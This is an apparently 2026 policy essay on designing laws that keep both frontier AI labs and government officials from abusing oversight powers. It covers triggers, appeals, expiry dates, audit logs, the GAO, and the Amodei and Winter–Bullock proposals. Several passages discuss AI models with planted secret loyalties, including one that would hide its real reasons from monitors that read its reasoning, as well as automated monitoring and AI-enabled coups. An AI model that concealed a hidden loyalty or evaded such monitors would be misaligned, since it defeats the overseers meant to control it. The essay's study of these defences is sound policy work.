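Some legislators would rely on private assessors. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess labs. Fewer officials would then learn how to misuse the models. But the under secretary could refuse a licence to an organisation whose results displeased the president, and labs could hire the most lenient licensed assessor. To prevent this, the law could allow a licence to be revoked only for stated misconduct,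 after a hearing, and require someone other than the lab to choose its assessor.

Competent assessors are also scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's policy proposals, argues that policymakers have yet to build most of the institutions such a system needs. If there were only three good assessors, an official who removed one would greatly change the results.

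### What triggers it

Under the Frontier Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a lab's development work only if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This narrow trigger makes extortion harder, because the official has to allege something extreme. But it also means the secretary could not use the power during most of a plot by a lab's leaders. A secretly loyal model would hardly count as an imminent catastrophic risk while it is still inside the lab, and once it runs the army's drones, a suspension may be too late.

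A better design would require stronger evidence for stronger powers. Inspectors could read usage records at every lab without evidence of a problem, since routine inspection singles out no lab. A short stop could require specific evidence, such as a failed test or signs that someone had tampered with the training data. A long stop could require proof that satisfies a court. The law should also name secret loyalties as a reason for a stop.

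Triggers also have to apply early enough to cover internal use. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites an MIT mapping project which found that AI rules concentrate on deployment and later stages. By the time a model is deployed, a chief executive may have used it internally for months.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) favours conditional rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. It would also let an agency update the definition of which models are covered, because a fixed definition soon goes out of date. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base version of a leading model.

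An official could use the same flexibility to change a threshold to target one critic's model. New thresholds should therefore apply to every lab, and only to models whose training starts after the agency publishes them. This would slow the response to a sudden advance, but the agency could order a short emergency stop in the meantime.

### Evidence and published reasons

Unlike the letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline, an order to block a model should have to state the risk, the test that revealed it, and whether comparable models from other labs have the same ability. Officials could still treat two labs differently, but they would have to explain why in writing.

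Writing reasons takes time, and publishing them in full may show attackers which flaw to exploit. The agency could publish a summary at once and the rest after the lab has fixed the problem. Officials who wanted to hide a weak case would probably classify the evidence. The judge and congressional staff with security clearances should therefore see all of it, and the secrecy should lapse after perhaps 90 days unless the judge renews it.

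AI also makes it easy for officials to publish long, technical reasons that are false. The agency should have to keep the test data so that another team can repeat the test.

### Who can appeal

American courts took months to rule on Anthropic's cases, while Anthropic had hours to decide whether to obey. Under federal court rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Similarly, an agency could be allowed to block a model the same evening, with the order lapsing after 14 days unless officials persuaded a judge to extend it. Commerce lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, so under this rule it would have had to justify them in court to keep them past day 14.

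The agency should not be able to issue a second order on the same evidence. Otherwise it could keep a model offline indefinitely, 14 days at a time.

A judge who has only two weeks may release a dangerous model because the evidence is unclear. The law could require less proof of danger when a mistake would be irreversible, as it would be if a lab published the model's weights. Officials may also look for a friendly court, so the law could require each case to be assigned at random to a judge with the right clearances.

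Appeals by labs protect the public only when the lab and the officials disagree. If they collude, the agency approves a disloyal model and neither side appeals. Someone else therefore needs a right to challenge approvals, perhaps an audit team or the minority party on a congressional committee. Competitors might have useful evidence, but they would have a commercial reason to object to every approval.

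### Who else sees the findings

Reports to Congress restrain a president only if they reach people who might oppose him. If they go only to a committee chair from his own party, the chair can ignore them. The committee's senior member from the other party should receive the same reports at the same time and be able to request an audit without the chair's consent.

Sharing information with more people leads to more leaks, but most of them don't need the dangerous details. A legislator has to know that a model can break into military networks and which officials are using it, but doesn't need to know how the attack works.

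The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Donald Trump will still be president, so committee chairs will have a political reason to read these reports critically. But oversight that works only under divided government would fail the next time one party controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress, possibly as early as January 2029.

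### When it expires

Winter and Bullock point out that regulation is harder to change than people expect. Putting an expiry date on a power helps because officials must then ask for it again. The date could fall a few months after each presidential inauguration, so that no president inherits the power for a full term without a vote. Reporting duties could last indefinitely, since they give officials little power to abuse, while early access and the power to block would expire.

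The protection might lapse during a dangerous period because Congress is deadlocked, or supporters might slip a renewal into a huge spending bill that few members read. Officials could also keep a copy of a model after their access expires, so they should use it on the lab's own computers and never receive the weights.

### Rules for the government's own AI

All of these limits concern what officials may do to a lab, but a president could also seize power with AI that the government has already bought. Forethought's 2026 article *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* focuses on areas where the state has exclusive powers, such as the military, intelligence and law enforcement. Companies are badly placed to notice abuse there, because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data. Forethought therefore wants the legislature and the courts to do more to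 oversee the executive's use of AI.

One proposal would require agencies to log their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. Officials may not destroy such records without permission from the National Archives, so a commander who asked an AI to plan the arrest of legislators could not lawfully delete the request. The logs would be valuable to foreign spies, and an agency that stored its own logs could alter them or stop logging. An outside body should therefore hold a digital fingerprint of each log.

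Nobody could read all these logs, so Forethought suggests that software automatically flag suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or to a body like the secret court that approves national-security surveillance. It considers AI systems easier to audit than people, because they often reason in text and leave records that other AI systems can search. But a system with a secret loyalty might not write down its real reasons, so the search should also cover its actions.

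False alarms could overwhelm the committee that receives the flags. If agencies gave AI ten million tasks a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 100,000, the committee would get 100 false alarms a day. Someone planning a coup could deliberately trigger thousands more. The flags should therefore be limited to a few serious things, such as surveillance of judges, the domestic use of force, and attempts to disable the logs. The AI that does the searching should come from a different lab than the AI it checks, since otherwise both might be loyal to the same person.

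Whistleblowers can report what the logs don't record, including an order to turn off logging. Forethought wants staff in secret programmes to be able to speak to Congress, although this would make leaks somewhat more likely. A complaint may never reach Congress if it has to pass through an official whom the president can dismiss, so the law should let staff go directly to members of both parties.

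Forethought would also give the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, more capacity to examine AI in national security. The president cannot dismiss the GAO's head, who serves a 15-year term. The office can sue agencies for records, but under current law a president can exempt records on foreign intelligence activities. An abusive president would use that exemption, so it should not cover the AI logs. Congress could also weaken the office by cutting its budget.

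The most direct protection is a legal limit on how much autonomous force one person may command. Only a Pentagon directive governs American autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could rescind it at any time. Davidson suggests that 10% of military systems would be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. If that is right and the law limited each commander to 1%, a coup would need at least ten commanders, any of whom could refuse or warn someone.

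Such a limit could be disastrous in a war against an enemy that had none. Congress could apply the limit only to domestic use, or require software that stops most weapons from working inside the country. The president might still find ten loyal commanders, or order an engineer to change the software. Separate teams would have to control the software, much as they would control a lab's models.

Forethought accepts that some of these rules would slow the adoption of AI, and it prefers those that hardly reduce what the armed forces can do. It suggests adding the rules to the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to approve every year, which is easier than passing a separate law.

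### When nobody is responsible

More overseers can also leave nobody responsible. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including American licence-plate readers, British facial recognition vans and Lavender, an Israeli military system. It followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to current use, and looked for features that enabled authoritarian practices.

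They found these features in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations; they had expected the two to differ greatly. Governments had used administrative data for policing or political punishment, and the law had gaps that left it unable to deter misuse. Some systems recorded traits that identified vulnerable groups. Where rules required human oversight, users often followed them so poorly that the oversight was meaningless.

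Central control made some systems dangerous because security and military bodies often faced no formal oversight. But Sania and colleagues found that accountability could also fail in fragmented systems. When many agencies and companies share responsibility, each can blame another, and the system becomes entrenched.

The study covers only six systems, some of them partly secret, and had to rely on public information. It doesn't show how often fragmentation causes harm or whether it is worse than centralisation. None of the six systems oversees an AI lab, so the lesson applies to labs only by analogy.

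It is still a good warning for anyone who wants to divide oversight among several bodies, as measure B did. If five bodies receive the same alarming report, each may assume that another will act. The law should name one body that has to respond within a fixed time and let the others act if it doesn't. It should also make one named official accountable for each decision, even when several bodies can check it.

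The finding about human oversight also applies to rules that require several people to approve a dangerous use of AI, because those people may approve every request out of habit. An auditor could test them by occasionally submitting a request they ought to refuse.

### Europe, Illinois and California

The European Commission has the broadest formal powers over frontier models of any regulator outside China. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI, the kind that frontier labs build. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its interface or source code, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

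The Commission could abuse these powers in a trade dispute, perhaps by fining American labs for things it overlooked in a European one, but the EU's Court of Justice can review its decisions and cancel a fine. The Commission's powers would contribute little to a coup because it has no army. National governments have armies, but the act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't restrain them in the areas that worry Forethought most.

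Winter and Bullock want the European Parliament to supervise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that handles frontier AI models. They also note that Europe will probably learn less than the United States about the most advanced models, because most frontier companies are American.

Illinois is due to require independent audits from 2028. An auditor who can report but not block gives state officials little direct leverage over a lab. The greater danger is that the lab influences the auditor, especially if the lab chooses and pays it. California's registry of auditors makes it easier to see who is qualified, but whoever keeps a registry can favour friendly firms or remove a critical one. State courts could review a removal, but it would be harder to detect that a good auditor had never been listed.

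California's transparency law also may not protect some employees who report secret loyalties. Winter and Bullock explain that its special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks. An engineer on another team who found a secret loyalty might not qualify. The state's general protection for people who report illegal acts might not apply either, because planting a secret loyalty may not be illegal.

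An important advantage of state oversight is that a president can't dismiss the officials who carry it out. States usually lack the means to protect very sensitive reports, so Winter and Bullock would leave detailed reporting to the federal government and have states publish less sensitive information until a federal law replaces the state laws. But a federal law could also remove the states' role without putting much in its place. *Free to Build* (AI Central, 2026) reports that a bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years and given the federal testing centre $100 million a year, about ten times its current budget. A president who controlled that centre would then have had better technical staff and fewer rival regulators.

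### Amodei's proposal

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the most detailed plan by the head of a frontier lab. It sets out five principles for a law that would apply to companies at or near the frontier. The table uses summaries of the plan by Hot Air and by Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*. The last two columns are judgements about how each principle would work.

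| Principle | How it restrains labs | What it needs to restrain officials |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before training or internal use | Leaders have to explain a model before they can use it in private | Copies for legislators of both parties, as well as evaluators or regulators |
| Tests by agencies or licensed private bodies, with power to block training and release | Outsiders can stop a dangerous model early | A deadline in court, published reasons and protection for testers |
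| Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's | A secret project is harder to hide | A ban on passing model weights or staff gossip to political officials |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones | Inspectors have time to look for a hidden loyalty | A maximum length, and a vote in Congress to exceed it |
| Capability thresholds, with blocks on models that lack matching safeguards | Labs can't race ahead of their own security | Equal thresholds for all labs and an agency outside the president's control |

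The plan would restrain labs considerably. Anthropic now makes itself wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei said this wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI still considers the proposed wait too short.

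The wait would probably exempt work on alignment, security and safety. The exemption is sensible in general, but planting a secret loyalty in a model changes what the model is aligned with, so a chief executive could present that work as alignment research. Embedded evaluators should see everything a lab does under the exemption.

The plan is weaker at restraining the government. Its main explicit restraint is a defined administrative process that officials would have to follow before blocking a model. That would be an improvement on Fable 5, but an agency could follow the process perfectly and still favour the president's friends. It could also extend the wait substantially, which might be nearly as useful for extortion as a power to block. Amodei names CAISSI as the sort of agency that could set the thresholds, but by November its staff were reporting informally to the White House. Unless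 Congress first made CAISSI independent, the president's aides would in effect decide which models were too capable.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. Quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam runs an AI company and has his own reasons to dislike regulation, but he has identified the largest gap in the plan. Drafters could mostly fill it with court deadlines, shared findings and expiry dates.

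Amodei models the embedded evaluators on bank examiners, who work closely with a bank for years and can discover a great deal. But American examiners' findings are confidential, and banks generally may not publish them, so outsiders rarely learn how hard an examiner pressed. Financial regulators have also faced accusations of jawboning. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered claims that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. It ruled unanimously that such coercion, if proved, would violate the right to free speech. Evaluators in labs should therefore have to record every request they make, in a log that an outside auditor can read.

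Amodei has a large commercial interest in the plan. Hot Air puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion after its stock market launch in November, and Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the essay. Anthropic already follows parts of the plan, so a law might cost it less than it would cost its rivals, and Anthropic could gain if the law slowed a competitor that was about to overtake it. But the plan would also bind Anthropic more tightly than its own 14-day rule, and would give new powers to an administration that had already taken the company's best models offline. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to examine the thresholds, the exemptions and the choice of evaluators closely, because a small change in wording there could favour one company.

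Bullock agrees with much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will support a law based on it. He says its lobbyists have backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would override some state laws and let the government block only models that posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Bullock takes this as evidence that Anthropic wants as little democratic oversight as possible.

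He may be right about the motive, but a narrow power to block is also one of the better protections against an abusive president. The October draft seems much harder to defend on its treatment of states. It would have weakened overseers who don't answer to the president, which would have helped both the labs and the White House. The essay is better on this point. In a passage thezvi quotes, Amodei says federal law should set a minimum and states should be free to go further in most areas.

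OpenAI has proposed a form of oversight that would restrain officials more and labs less. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release. That limit would give officials little leverage, but a chief executive could ignore the evaluator's findings.

### Building capacity before using it

Winter and Bullock would postpone most of these powers. They think governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while hiring experts, collecting information and learning to test models. They argue that AI as important as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what rules it will require, and that competent institutions take years to build. A government that starts preparing only when the danger is obvious will probably act late and clumsily.

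They would spend almost unlimited public money on this, because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the expense. The burden on companies would be small. A reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. Independent audits come after reporting, and check whether a lab's safety plan is adequate and whether the lab follows it.

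They take the danger of government abuse seriously, so they left wider emergency powers out of their recommendations. They also argue that many ways of making a government more competent do little to help it threaten citizens. For example, they think an agency that is very good at testing models is unlikely to cause much harm.

The Fable 5 suspension partly supports the case for building government expertise, because a better-prepared government might have asked for a narrower fix than export controls. But Commerce already had a testing centre with technical staff, and such expertise helps only if the people making the decision have to consult it.

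Winter and Bullock's protection against abuse is also incomplete. They want Congress and the White House to supervise the agencies, but White House supervision can restrain only an overzealous regulator, not the president. Their essay, published in April 2026, recommended giving the testing centre a permanent legal basis and more funding. The White House took closer control of the centre later that year, and it would have gained more expertise if the centre had been larger.

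Congress should make the testing centre independent before giving it more power. It could first protect the director's term, require publication and guarantee the centre's budget for several years, then expand the staff, and only afterwards consider a power to block. Waiting for all of this would be a mistake if the danger from labs grows faster than expected, so Congress could now pass a narrow blocking power that takes effect only if a court finds that a specified danger has appeared.

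### Signs to monitor

After a measure takes effect, the public needs a way to notice when officials start to abuse it. Each sign in this table can have an innocent explanation, so the response should transfer the power to someone else without ending oversight of the labs. If a dismissal ended oversight, a lab with allies in the White House would want more dismissals.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Response |
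|---|---|---|
| Officials dismiss an evaluator or the head of the testing agency | Misconduct or poor work | Require published reasons, send the evaluator's files to the GAO, and suspend the agency's power to block until the Senate confirms a successor, with a court handling urgent cases |
| The agency stops publishing its findings | A lab is still fixing a flaw | Send the full results to both parties in Congress after 60 days, and let an independent tester repeat the work |
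| Officials act against one lab but ignore similar models | The lab's model really is more dangerous | Test all comparable models in the same way, and make officials justify the difference in court |
| Officials keep exclusive access for longer than the law allowed | A serious flaw takes time to repair | Give legislators and auditors the same access at once, and end the extension unless a court approves it |

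Selective enforcement is the hardest of these to prove because there are so few labs. Suppose five labs were equally likely to deserve a block. By chance, two consecutive blocks would fall on the same lab 20% of the time, and three would do so 4% of the time. Even three would be weak evidence of selective enforcement if that lab had the most capable models. Test results for all five labs would be much more informative than the number of blocks, so the agency should have to keep those results in a comparable form.

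Longer periods of exclusive government access are easier to notice. AI Central reports that an earlier draft of the American order called for a 90-day review instead of a 30-day one. If five labs each released two models a year, a 90-day review could give officials access to at least one unreleased model at almost any time.

Somebody outside the executive has to watch for these signs. Forethought suggests an automated public tracker of executive orders, agency directives, purchases and changes to what is classified, along with systematic requests for government records. A tracker could reveal a dismissal or an extension within days, though it would miss most activity in classified programmes.

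The responses should start automatically where possible, because a president can veto a new law that would take a power away from him. The trigger should be a plain fact, such as a missed publication date, or a finding by a court. Congress can't simply let the GAO decide when they start, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give the GAO's head executive power.

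The Congress that meets in January 2027 can do some of this without the president's signature. Its committees can hold hearings, demand documents and ask the GAO for audits. Automatic responses need a law, which requires either the president's agreement or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The annual defence bill is probably the best opportunity, because vetoing it would also delay military measures the president wants.
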